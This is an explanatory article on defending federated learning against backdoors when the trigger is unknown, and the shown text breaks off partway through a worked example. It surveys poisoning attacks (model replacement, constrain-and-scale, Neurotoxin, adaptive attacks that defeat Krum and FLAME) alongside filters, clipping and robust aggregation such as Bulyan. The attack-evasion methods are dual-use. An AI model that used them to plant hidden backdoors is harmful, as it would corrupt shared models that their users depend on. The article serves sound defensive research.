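# Layered defences against backdoors in federated learning when the trigger is unknown

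## Federated learning, backdoors, and what a server can check without the trigger

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate parties without requiring them to share that data. The participants, or clients, train the model on their own data and send only their changes to the model back to a central server, which merges them. A phone maker can use this method to improve next-word prediction without collecting what people type, and hospitals can train a shared image classifier without pooling their scans. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

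This leaves the server with little to check. A client can send back a change that it trained on falsified data or edited by hand, and the merged model may then contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. The trigger is a pattern, phrase or kind of input that the attacker chose. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack on federated learning. Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to spot or weaken poisoned contributions. Each relies on some indirect sign, and an attacker who knows the sign can often avoid producing it. A layered defence combines several checks or corrections so that one can catch what another misses. Whether that works depends on what each check measures and how an attacker evades it.

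### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them, and each round has four steps.

1. The server picks a set $S_t$ of clients at random and sends them the current global model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains a copy on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and arrives at a local model $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends back its update, the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
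4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model.

The averaging step is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k},$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves in a round. With $\eta = 1$ the new model is simply the weighted average of the local models. The weights $n_k$ come from the clients themselves, and a malicious client can claim a huge dataset to gain influence. For that reason two works that matter a good deal later, the layered defence of Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, and the benchmark of Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, give every client the same weight.

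A model in this setting is a long list of numbers, called weights, so a client's update is a vector. Its length is how far the client moved the model, and its direction shows which weights the client raised or lowered, and in what proportion.

A plain average offers no protection. Suppose client 1 has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and wants the global model to become $w^*$. It sends $\beta(w^* - w_t)$ with $\beta = \sum_k n_k / (\eta\, n_1)$. The averaging cancels the factor $\beta$, and the new global model is $w^*$ plus whatever the honest clients contributed. With ten equally weighted clients and $\eta = 1$, the attacker only has to multiply its update by ten. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues had already proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), that if the server combines the vectors by any fixed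 linear rule, a single participant who knows the other vectors can make the result any vector it likes. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a street-sign detector that works well until someone puts a certain sticker on a stop sign, and then reports a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger. In the notation of the FLAME paper, a backdoored model $G'$ gives the attacker's chosen answer on every input in a trigger set and agrees with the clean model $G$ on all other inputs.

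Two numbers describe the outcome. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output, and main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x \in \tilde{D} : f(x) = \tau\}}{|\tilde{D}|}, \qquad \text{MTA} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) \in D : f(x) = y\}}{|D|}.$$

Here $\tilde{D}$ is a set of triggered inputs, $\tau$ is the attacker's target, and $D$ is an ordinary test set. If the detector labels 940 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly and classifies 180 of 200 stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs, main-task accuracy is 94% and attack success rate is 90%. An attacker wants both to be high. Some papers call attack success rate "backdoor accuracy".

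Training continues after an attack, so a single figure can mislead. Dao and colleagues therefore report three: the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest rate in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack stops in which the rate stays above 50%.

Defences that exclude updates are also judged by their precision, the share of excluded updates that were malicious, and their recall, the share of malicious updates that were excluded. Their false positive rate is based on false exclusions, meaning honest updates wrongly removed, and Dao and colleagues measure it in rounds with no attacker. Papers use these names differently, so comparing results requires checking the definitions. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' survey defines a "true positive rate" by the formula that Dao and colleagues use for precision.

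### What the attacker controls, and the honest-majority assumption

In the usual threat model, the attacker fully controls some clients but not the honest clients or the server's aggregation. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this control covers the clients' data, the training procedure and its settings, and the weights of the finished model before submission, and the attacker can change all of these from round to round. Papers differ on what the attacker knows. FLAME assumes an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the server's defences, whereas Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. A good score against an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule is weaker evidence that a defence works than the same score against one who knows the defences fully.

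Most defences also assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than $n/2$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious. They assume this because a server without trusted data can only compare updates with each other, so an attacker who sends most of the updates can determine what the server treats as normal.

An honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round. Sun and colleagues point out that when clients are selected at random, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten per round, the expected number of malicious clients is three, but about 14% of rounds will have five or more and therefore no honest majority. Larger rounds or fewer attackers make this much rarer.

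### One round or many, fixed triggers or optimised ones

A single-shot attack inserts the backdoor in one round, normally by model replacement, which requires an update with a very large norm. It works best when the global model has nearly converged, because honest updates are then small and change the backdoored model little. In a multi-shot attack, malicious clients take part whenever the server happens to select them over a series of rounds. Each update can contribute a small part of the backdoor, so none needs scaling up. A fixed-frequency attack, used for convenience in experiments, falls between the two and has one attacker take part at regular intervals. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, the attacker appears once every ten rounds. A defence against a single-shot attack has one conspicuous update to catch, while a defence against a multi-shot attack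 faces many inconspicuous ones, any of which may leave some of the backdoor in the model.

Triggers can be fixed or optimised. A fixed trigger is a pattern the attacker chooses in advance, such as a white patch in the corner of an image. For an optimised trigger, the attacker uses the current global model to compute a pattern that already resembles features of the target class. Dao and colleagues describe two attacks that use optimised triggers. A3FL tunes a small patch, and IBA trains a separate network to generate the perturbation. Such a trigger may fool even a clean model some of the time, so part of the measured success rate may not come from poisoning. The malicious client probably also needs to change the model less, which leaves a smaller change to hide.

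In a distributed attack, each malicious client trains on only a fragment of the trigger, and the attacker later presents the full trigger. Semantic backdoors need no pattern added to the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird, and Sun and colleagues mention a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". An edge-case attack uses rare inputs that honest clients hardly ever train on, so honest training does little to correct the false label.

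### Four ways a poisoned update can look

The FLAME paper classifies poisoned models by how their weight vectors differ from those of honest models. Some point in a different direction because the client trained for long on a large share of poisoned data, which pulls the weights towards the backdoor task. Others have an ordinary direction but are unusually long because the attacker scaled them for model replacement.

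A third kind of attack changes only part of the model. One method that Dao and colleagues describe finds the few layers on which the backdoor most depends and poisons only those. Another, Neurotoxin, confines the backdoor to weights that honest clients seldom change, so that later honest training does not overwrite it. Such changes are hard to notice when the server measures distance over the whole model. In a model with 10 million weights, if two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 per weight, the distance between them is about 31.6. If an attacker shifts all 50,000 weights in one layer by a further 0.02 each, and the shift is unrelated to the ordinary differences, the distance over the whole model grows to about 31.9, or 1%. Within that layer, the distance more than doubles, from about 2.2 to 5. The choice of what to measure can therefore matter more than where the server sets its threshold.

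Finally, a poisoned update may hardly differ from an honest one. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale method, the attacker adds a penalty to its training objective for anything the server's detector would find unusual, so training looks for weights that both serve the backdoor and pass the check. Projected gradient descent pulls the local model back into a small ball around the global model after each stretch of training. If the attacker plans to multiply its update by $\beta$ and knows that the server accepts updates of length up to $M$, it uses a ball of radius $M/\beta$. FLAME concedes that no filter can be sure of finding every such model, since the attacker controls both the angle and the length of its update.

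### What the server can still observe

A server that knew the trigger could add it to some test images, run each local model on them and discard any model that gave the wrong answer. Without the trigger, the server cannot run this test, and the ordinary accuracy test is nearly useless because a good backdoor does not change main-task accuracy. The accuracy test does expose an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that one of the best known, Neural Cleanse, works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes, and so cannot detect a semantic backdoor in a text model with thousands of possible outputs.

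A server that doesn't know the trigger most often checks each update's length, direction and distance from other updates, both overall and layer by layer. It can also run the local models on harmless inputs, which need not contain the trigger or come from any client, and compare their outputs. BackdoorIndicator, for example, uses out-of-distribution data to add a small extra task to the global model, then tests how the returned models behave on that task.

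The remaining source is each client's history. FLDetector, another filter, predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones and treats a persistent mismatch as suspicious, so it needs clients that take part repeatedly. Sun and colleagues consider 10 million clients realistic for phones, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. Even with 1,000 selected, a given phone would take part about once in 10,000 rounds. History is therefore useful mainly in small federations, such as a dozen hospitals.

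These checks require the server to inspect individual updates, which it often may not do. Updates can leak private training data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that anomaly detection is incompatible with secure aggregation, though they allowed that later systems might add it without exposing clients' training data. FLAME uses a protocol in which several parties jointly compute the checks without seeing the updates themselves. Most experiments, including those of Dao and colleagues, assume that the server can read every update. They also assume that it has no clean data, since holding such data would defeat part of the purpose of federated learning.

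### Why honest clients look suspicious

If clients received training examples at random, the average loss $F_k$ on client $k$'s data would in expectation equal the loss $f$ on all clients' data. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. Real clients' data differ. One person types in Welsh, another writes about football, and one hospital treats mostly children. McMahan and colleagues call the data non-IID when $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$.

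Honest clients have different data, so their updates push the model in different directions. Each client also trains for several passes on a small dataset and tends to overfit it, which drives the local models further apart. Federated learning works because averaging evens out these differences, but a defence that looks for outliers acts before the averaging, when the differences are greatest. If only one client types in Welsh, its update may well be the most unusual in the round. If the defence excludes that update, the model never learns Welsh, yet overall accuracy may barely change. The wide spread of honest updates also makes it easier for a careful attacker to hide a malicious one.

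Many filters treat outlying updates as suspicious, but FoolsGold, an aggregation rule, reduces the weight of updates that are too similar, on the theory that colluding clients share a goal while honest ones each have their own data. In the same round, the two approaches can flag opposite clients. Which assumption is more accurate depends on how unevenly the data are distributed across clients. Experimenters set this themselves, commonly by splitting a dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, in which a lower $\alpha$ makes the shares more uneven. Dao and colleagues found $\alpha$ values from 0.2 to 0.9 in the literature.

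### The building blocks

Nearly all layered designs draw on the same small stock of operations. Two of them measure how far apart a pair of vectors lies:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}, \qquad e_{ij} = \|W_i - W_j\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (w_i^k - w_j^k)^2}.$$

Cosine distance $c_{ij}$ depends only on the angle between two vectors, while Euclidean distance $e_{ij}$ also depends on their lengths. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ have cosine distance 0 and Euclidean distance 2, so only Euclidean distance can reveal scaling. The server may compare whole local models or only the updates. This choice doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because the shared global model cancels in the subtraction, but it does affect cosine distance, because a large shared global model makes all the angles between local models small.

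Clipping limits length. The server replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/M)},$$

which leaves an update shorter than the bound $M$ untouched and shrinks a longer one to length $M$. Its direction stays as it was, so a malicious client still gets a vote, though no longer ten votes. Gaussian noise often follows: the server adds an independent random draw from $N(0,\sigma^2)$ to every coordinate, hoping to blur a finely tuned backdoor more than the main task. The practice comes from differential privacy, a formal guarantee that a result reveals little about any one contributor. Sun and colleagues add much less noise than privacy would require, since too much of it damages the main task.

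Robust aggregation replaces the average itself. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the $m$ values and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x, \qquad 0 \le \beta < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

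where $U_k$ holds the values that survive. Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for one weight. The plain mean is 2.64, while the median and the 20% trimmed mean both come to 1.1. If all malicious values lie on one side, $\beta$ must be at least the malicious share to remove them, so the server has to guess that share.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole vector. For $n$ vectors, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it gives each a score

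$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \|V_i - V_j\|^2,$$

summed over the $n-f-2$ vectors closest to $V_i$, and outputs the vector with the lowest score. Leaving out the far ones is essential. If the sum ran over all vectors, some attackers could send extreme values to drag the centre of the whole set away, and one more could place its vector at the new centre and win. The rule requires $n > 2f + 2$, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) states as $n \ge 2f+3$. A later variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) keeps the $n-f$ nearest, counting the vector itself, and has a guarantee for any $f < n/2$.

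Multi-Krum averages $m$ selected vectors to use more of the honest clients' work than Krum, which selects only one. Blanchard and colleagues describe two versions. The first runs Krum repeatedly and removes the selected vector from the pool each time. The second needs less computation because it takes the $m$ vectors with the best scores in one pass. They proved their guarantee only for the first version.

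That guarantee rests on conditions that are hard to meet in federated learning. It assumes that honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution, and it requires $\kappa(n,f)\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|$. Here $g$ is the true gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the spread of the honest vectors around it, and $\kappa$ is a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For $n = 20$ and $f = 4$, $\kappa$ is about 9.5, so the spread must stay below roughly a tenth of the gradient's length. Near convergence, a stage that suits a single-shot attack, the gradient shrinks and the condition fails. Even when the condition holds, the theorem concerns convergence on the main task, and a model can converge on that task while still misreading a stop sign that has a sticker on it.

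The last three tools help a server find groups among the updates. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces millions of coordinates to a few. It finds the direction along which the updates vary most,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta})\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is their mean, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The server keeps each update's position along the first few. A poisoned update stands out there only if the backdoor accounts for a good part of the variation, and with non-IID data the honest differences may account for most of it.

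K-means sorts points into a preset number $K$ of clusters. It seeks centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$ that make $\sum_i \min_j \|x_i - c_j\|^2$ small by repeatedly assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Because $K$ is fixed, K-means with $K = 2$ splits a round's updates into two groups even when every client is honest. HDBSCAN doesn't need a preset number of clusters. It groups points that lie densely together, sets the distance for each cluster according to the local density, and marks points that fit no cluster as outliers. Neither method identifies which cluster is malicious. Designers usually keep the largest cluster, which again assumes that most clients are honest.

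## Why several weak filters might beat one, and when they do not

A server that runs a single check has to guess how the attacker will behave. A limit on update length stops model replacement but not a short update in an unusual direction. A check on direction may catch that update but miss a change to a single layer, and a layer-by-layer comparison may miss a backdoor spread thinly over all the layers. Adding a mediocre filter that measures something new can therefore help more than improving an existing one.

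The value of an extra filter depends on which attackers it misses and which honest clients it excludes, and published detection rates are a poor guide to that. *Color Matters* (2026), a study of how a trigger's colour affects federated backdoors, points out that researchers still test most defences on a narrow range of fixed triggers. If two filters both catch the same white patch, that result doesn't show whether one would catch triggers the other misses.

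### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 100 clients in a round are malicious, and that each filter misses 30% of the malicious updates and flags 10% of the honest ones. The server drops an update if any filter flags it.

One filter leaves 6 malicious and 72 honest updates, so the malicious share falls from 20% to 7.7%. With three filters whose errors are independent, a malicious update passes all three with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$ and an honest one with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. On average, 0.54 malicious and 58.3 honest updates remain, so the malicious share falls to 0.9%.

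If all three filters miss the same six attackers but exclude honest clients independently, six malicious and 58.3 honest updates remain. The malicious share is then 9.3%, which is worse than with one filter, because the two added filters remove about 14 more honest updates and no more malicious ones.

Each filter changes the ratio of malicious to honest updates by a simple factor:

$$\frac{M'}{H'} = \frac{M}{H}\cdot\frac{q}{1-p}.$$

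Here $M$ and $H$ are the numbers of malicious and honest updates that reach the filter, and $M'$ and $H'$ are the numbers that pass it. The filter misses a fraction $q$ of the malicious updates and excludes a fraction $p$ of the honest ones. Adding it lowers the malicious share only if $q < 1-p$. But $q$ is measured on malicious updates that have already passed the earlier filters, so a filter that catches 70% of malicious updates on its own may catch none of these.

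| Filters and rule | Malicious left | Honest left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One filter | 6 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Three, independent errors, one flag excludes | 0.54 | 58.3 | 0.9% |
| Three, same attackers missed, one flag excludes | 6 | 58.3 | 9.3% |
| Three, independent errors, two flags exclude | 4.3 | 77.8 | 5.3% |

Each added filter excludes more honest updates, even when everything else goes well. If one flag is enough to exclude an update, three independent filters remove 27% of honest updates and ten would remove 65%. Requiring two flags out of three nearly eliminates this loss but lets through eight times as many attackers. A vote among eleven independent filters would do much better: about 1.9% of accepted updates would be malicious, and almost no honest updates would be lost. But eleven independent filters seem hard to find when the server has little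 more than lengths, angles and distances to work with.

It also matters which honest clients the filters exclude. In the example the exclusions are random, so a client excluded in one round will probably be included in the next. With non-IID data the filters are more likely to agree on the same unusual clients, such as the only one whose user types in Welsh. If they agree completely, they exclude only 8 honest clients instead of 22, and the malicious share would be slightly lower, but they could exclude the same 8 in every round.

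### Why misses tend to coincide

Software engineers tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output, in the hope that the versions will not fail together. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a version, then ran each version through a million automated tests. According to Ganssle, an engineer who later described the experiment, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the results rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

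Diversity can still help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) finds clear evidence that diverse software versions improve reliability, but says that assessing how far their failures depend on each other is both necessary and hard. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that the same probabilistic reasoning applies to layers of security.

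Misses can coincide even if nobody copies anyone else's design, because some cases are hard for every filter. Say that half of the 20 attackers are careless and half are careful, and that each filter misses 10% of the careless ones and 50% of the careful ones. The average miss rate is still 30%. Three filters that err independently within each group now miss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^3) = 0.063$$

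of all attackers, against 0.027 before, and the malicious share more than doubles to 2.1%. Something like this seems likely in federated learning. A client that trains briefly on a few poisoned examples sends an update with an ordinary length, an ordinary direction and an ordinary distance from the rest. Adding a Euclidean filter to one for length and one for angle does not bring in a wholly new sign either, since Euclidean distance depends on both.

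### An attacker who knows the filters

So far we have assumed that malicious updates pass the filters only by chance. Even then, with three independent filters, the probability that at least one of the 20 malicious updates passes is $1 - 0.973^{20}$, or 42% per round, and over ten rounds it is above 99%. Whether one accepted update does much damage depends partly on clipping and later honest training.

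An adaptive attacker can design its updates to pass every filter. Each filter accepts some set of possible updates, and the layered defence accepts only updates that lie in all of those sets. The attacker needs one update in this overlap that still plants the backdoor. Once it has a way to make such updates, it can reuse it, and a 30% miss rate measured on other attacks doesn't predict how often it will succeed. Adding filters shrinks the overlap, but the overlap must still have room for honest updates, which vary widely when the data is non-IID.

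In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in the neighbouring field of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. They attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of how each one worked, and compared how much they had to distort an image to succeed.

Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if the outputs disagree too much. Its designers had good reason to combine the two changes, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. They reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence. Warren He and colleagues got past it with every image they tried. On handwritten digits, they needed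 23% more distortion than against colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs they needed less than against colour reduction alone (0.60 compared with 0.95), probably because their search did not always find the smallest distortion that would work. A second defence, an ensemble of classifiers that each specialise in some of the classes, raised the distortion needed by 81% over an undefended classifier but did not stop any of the attacks.

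In the remaining test, which is the closest to the worked example, He and colleagues combined three detectors designed separately by different researchers, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The distortion an attacker needed rose from 0.11 with no defence to 0.18, which is still too little to notice. They also built examples against each detector alone and tried them on the other two. Two of the detectors were trained networks, and the third used a density estimate, which measures how typical an image's internal representation is. Examples that fooled one network also fooled the density estimate 96% of the time, and for the other network the figure was 92%. Examples built against the density estimate fooled the networks only 21% and 18% of the time. Adding a network to the density estimate therefore helped much more than adding the density estimate to a network.

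Federated learning differs from this setting in ways that help both the defender and the attacker. The defences in the 2017 result judged one finished image at a time by fixed rules, so the attacker could check beforehand whether an image would pass. A federated filter usually compares each update with those of other clients, which an ordinary attacker can't see and has to estimate. A poisoned update must also survive averaging and later training, so forcing the attacker to use a weaker update may help the defender more than forcing them to use a slightly noisier image. But the federated attacker may control several clients and has many rounds to work with. The 2017 result is a reason to test layered defences against adaptive attackers, but we can't use it to predict how well those defences will work.

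*ATHENA* (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same kind of attack. It found that two or three weak defences rarely cover every type of attacker, but that many diverse ones can complement each other. Its weak defences are classifiers, each trained on a differently transformed version of the data, and an ensemble rule such as majority voting combines their outputs. A designer can create many such transformations, but a federated server has far fewer distinct signs of an attack to check for.

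*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest federated counterpart to the 2017 study. The attacker knows the defence and its settings, as well as the honest updates in each round, which is more than most real attackers could know. In tests with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one malicious client was enough to defeat either Krum (97% attack success rate) or clipping to a fixed bound (90%). FLAME, which is itself a layered defence, failed against two malicious clients (56%) and did worse against eight (98%).

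Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update deviates from the average honest one. Filters, clipping and robust aggregation all work best against large deviations, so stacking them leaves small ones open. Another kind of defence repairs the merged model after averaging, for example by fine-tuning it on clean data. This works best on weakly planted backdoors, which come from small deviations. If the filters stop every deviation above $\delta_1$ and the repair removes every backdoor from a deviation below $\delta_2$, an attacker can succeed only in the gap

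$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1,$$

and the gap closes once $\delta_2$ exceeds $\delta_1$. They conjecture that some pairs of defences achieve this.

Their results support the conjecture for some pairs. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client. With eight malicious clients out of 20, adding fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 98% to 14% for FLAME, from nearly 100% to 27% for Krum, and from 99% to 36% for Multi-Metrics, a filter that merges three distance measures into one score. But clipping plus fine-tuning failed against four malicious clients, and median-of-means, a robust aggregation rule, failed against two with or without fine-tuning. Combining complementary defences is evidently not enough if one lets through more than the other can repair.

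These results have other limitations. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as unbroken while the attack's success rate stays under 50%, so the 36% counts as a success for the defender even though more than a third of triggered inputs still get the attacker's answer. The server needs 2,000 clean examples, which many federated systems don't have. Main-task accuracy with FLAME was 80% without fine-tuning and 75% with it. Fenaux and colleagues also argue that the best attack on the filter must be the best attack on the pair, but the results would look weaker if someone designed a better attack on both parts together.

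### When one filter changes the input of the next

The worked example uses fixed error rates for every filter, but many filters have no fixed threshold. They compare an update with the median of the round or with a cluster, both of which change when an earlier filter removes some clients.

Two filters that might each be harmless alone can do harm in sequence if the first eliminates the honest majority that the second needs. In a round with 12 honest clients and 8 malicious ones, a filter that keeps the largest cluster could work. But an earlier filter that looks for outliers might remove five honest clients with unusual data and none of the attackers, whose updates resemble each other. That leaves seven honest clients and eight malicious ones. If the two groups then form separate clusters, the second filter keeps the malicious cluster and excludes every remaining honest client.

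The effect can also favour the defender. Suppose a filter excludes any update whose length is more than three standard deviations above the mean, and it receives ten honest updates of length 1, one malicious update of length 3 and another of length 50. The longest update raises the mean to 5.25, so the update of length 3 is below average and passes. After the filter removes the longest update, the mean drops to 1.18 and the standard deviation to 0.57, so a second pass excludes the update of length 3 as well.

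Running all the filters on the full set and then combining their flags prevents the cluster from flipping in this way, but it loses the benefit of the second pass. It also does not stop an attacker from influencing a filter directly. Fenaux and colleagues note that in Multi-Metrics, every score depends on distances to the whole pool, so malicious updates affect the scores of honest clients. An attacker can therefore change honest clients' scores as well as its own.

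### Conflicts between defences of different kinds

Designers who add a repair step, a privacy mechanism or a watermark to a filter also need to know whether one defence undoes another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, looked for a way to find out without testing every combination. They required the method to predict correctly whether a combination works, handle more than two defences, leave the defences unmodified, and apply to many types of defence.

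The simplest existing rule permits a combination if the defences act at different stages, meaning before, during or after training. Duddu and colleagues found that this overlooks two causes of conflict. A later defence can overwrite the changes an earlier one made, or it can remove a weakness on which the earlier one relies. Some watermarks, for instance, are deliberate backdoors that let owners recognise their model, and a defence that removes backdoors will remove the watermark too. Their method, Def\Con, checks for both causes in four steps:

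1. If the two defences act at the same stage, go to step 2. Otherwise go to step 3.
2. Predict a conflict if the later defence changes the whole model or dataset. Predict none if it changes only particular records or outputs, or nothing at all.
3. If the earlier defence does not rely on a weakness such as a backdoor, predict no conflict. Otherwise go to step 4.
4. Predict a conflict if the later defence suppresses that weakness, and none if it doesn't.

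For three or more defences, the method checks them in pairs and tries different orders within a stage.

Duddu and colleagues first compared the predictions with results for eight pairs of defences that earlier researchers had tested. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method identifies correctly. Def\Con scored 90% and the simple rule 40%. They then tested 30 new pairs on images of clothing and faces, and counted a conflict if either defence did worse than it had alone on at least one dataset. Def\Con scored 81% on these pairs and the simple rule 36%. Def\Con's score rose to 86% after they tuned the defences' settings and one apparent conflict disappeared. Only eight of the 30 pairs had conflicted before tuning, so getting one of those eight right or wrong changes the score by about six points.

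In one case that Def\Con predicted correctly, fine-tuning on clean data cut recognition of a backdoor watermark on the clothing images from 99.9% to 10%. Def\Con wrongly predicted no conflict between adversarial training, which hardens a model against altered inputs, and pruning, which deletes parameters to remove backdoors. In the experiment, accuracy on altered clothing images fell from 77% with adversarial training alone to 46% with both. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the two defences depend on some of the same parameters, an overlap that none of the four steps would reveal.

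They did not test federated learning, and they left out pairs with the same objective, such as fine-tuning with pruning against backdoors, which are the pairs a layered backdoor defence uses. Parts of the reasoning still apply. BackdoorIndicator plants a small extra task in the global model and later checks how returned models perform on it, so pruning the model or adding noise before that check could weaken the signal it needs. Step 2 is less safe to apply. Under Step 2, two filters in a row would probably count as harmless because each removes only particular updates, yet removing five honest clients was enough to reverse the clustering filter's decision.

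## Selecting updates, then averaging robustly: Bulyan and nearest-neighbour mixing

Placing one check after another can do harm, but it also lets a designer choose a later step that addresses a known weakness of the earlier one. Bulyan does this with two aggregation rules, first selecting updates by their distance from each other and then taking a robust average of each weight separately. Nearest-neighbour mixing instead adds a step before the aggregation rule, blending each update with its neighbours so that the rule receives updates that differ less. Both methods have proven bounds on how far the result can stray from the honest clients' updates. They were designed mainly against attackers who want to ruin a model, so how well these bounds protect against a backdoor is a separate question.

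### A large change to a single weight

Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, measuring closeness over the whole vector. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that in a model with many weights, an update can be close to the others overall and still be far off in one coordinate.

In the earlier example of a model with 10 million weights, two honest updates differ by about 0.01 per weight and lie about 31.6 apart. Each honest update is only about 22.4 from the average of the honest updates. An attacker who can estimate this average can copy it, change one weight by 22, and still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. That weight is off by more than 2,000 times the ordinary difference, but Krum may well choose the malicious update because its score is as good as an honest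 update's.

Attackers have more room for this in larger models, because distances between honest updates grow with the square root of the number of weights $d$. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that the rules then in use leave an attacker a margin that grows at least like $\sqrt{d}$. They built an attack that exploits this margin, and it succeeded on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST.

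### Bulyan's two steps

Bulyan uses Krum, or a similar rule, and adds a check on every coordinate. With $n$ clients, at most $f$ of them malicious, it works as follows.

1. Selection: the server runs Krum, moves the winning update into a selected set, and repeats this on the remaining updates until the set holds $\theta = n - 2f$ of them.
2. Averaging: for each weight, the server finds the median of the $\theta$ selected values and averages the $\beta = \theta - 2f$ values nearest to it.

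The averaging step closely resembles the trimmed mean, but it drops the values farthest from the median, even if they are all on one side.

Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$ because each step discards $2f$ updates or values, and at least three must remain to average. The selection step stops at $n-2f$ updates so that its last pass has $2f+1$ to choose from. Honest updates then outnumber malicious ones even if all $f$ malicious updates are still there. If the step selected $n-f$ updates, the last pass would have only $f+1$ to choose from, and all but one might be malicious.

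At least $\theta - f = \beta + f$ of the selected updates are honest. For each weight, the server averages only the $\beta$ values closest to the median, so it leaves out at least $f$ honest values. A malicious value can therefore enter the average only if it is no farther from the median than at least $f$ honest values. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this reduces the attacker's margin on each weight to the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

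### A round with seven clients

This invented round has seven clients, the fewest Bulyan allows when one is malicious, so $\theta = 5$ and $\beta = 3$. Each update has two coordinates. The honest clients' values vary widely in the first, as they might with non-IID data, and hardly at all in the second.

| Client | Update | Selection step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | (0, 0.1) | dropped |
| 2, honest | (1, 0.0) | selected fourth |
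| 3, honest | (2, 0.2) | selected third |
| 4, honest | (6, 0.1) | selected second |
| 5, honest | (7, 0.2) | selected fifth |
| 6, honest | (8, 0.0) | dropped |
| 7, malicious | (4, 1.0) | selected first |

The honest average is (4, 0.1). The attacker has copied its first coordinate and multiplied the second by ten.

The five selection passes run on 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 updates, but the original Krum needs at least five when $f = 1$, and in the last pass it would have no neighbours to count. The example therefore uses the later variant, which scores each update by its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and works with as few as three.

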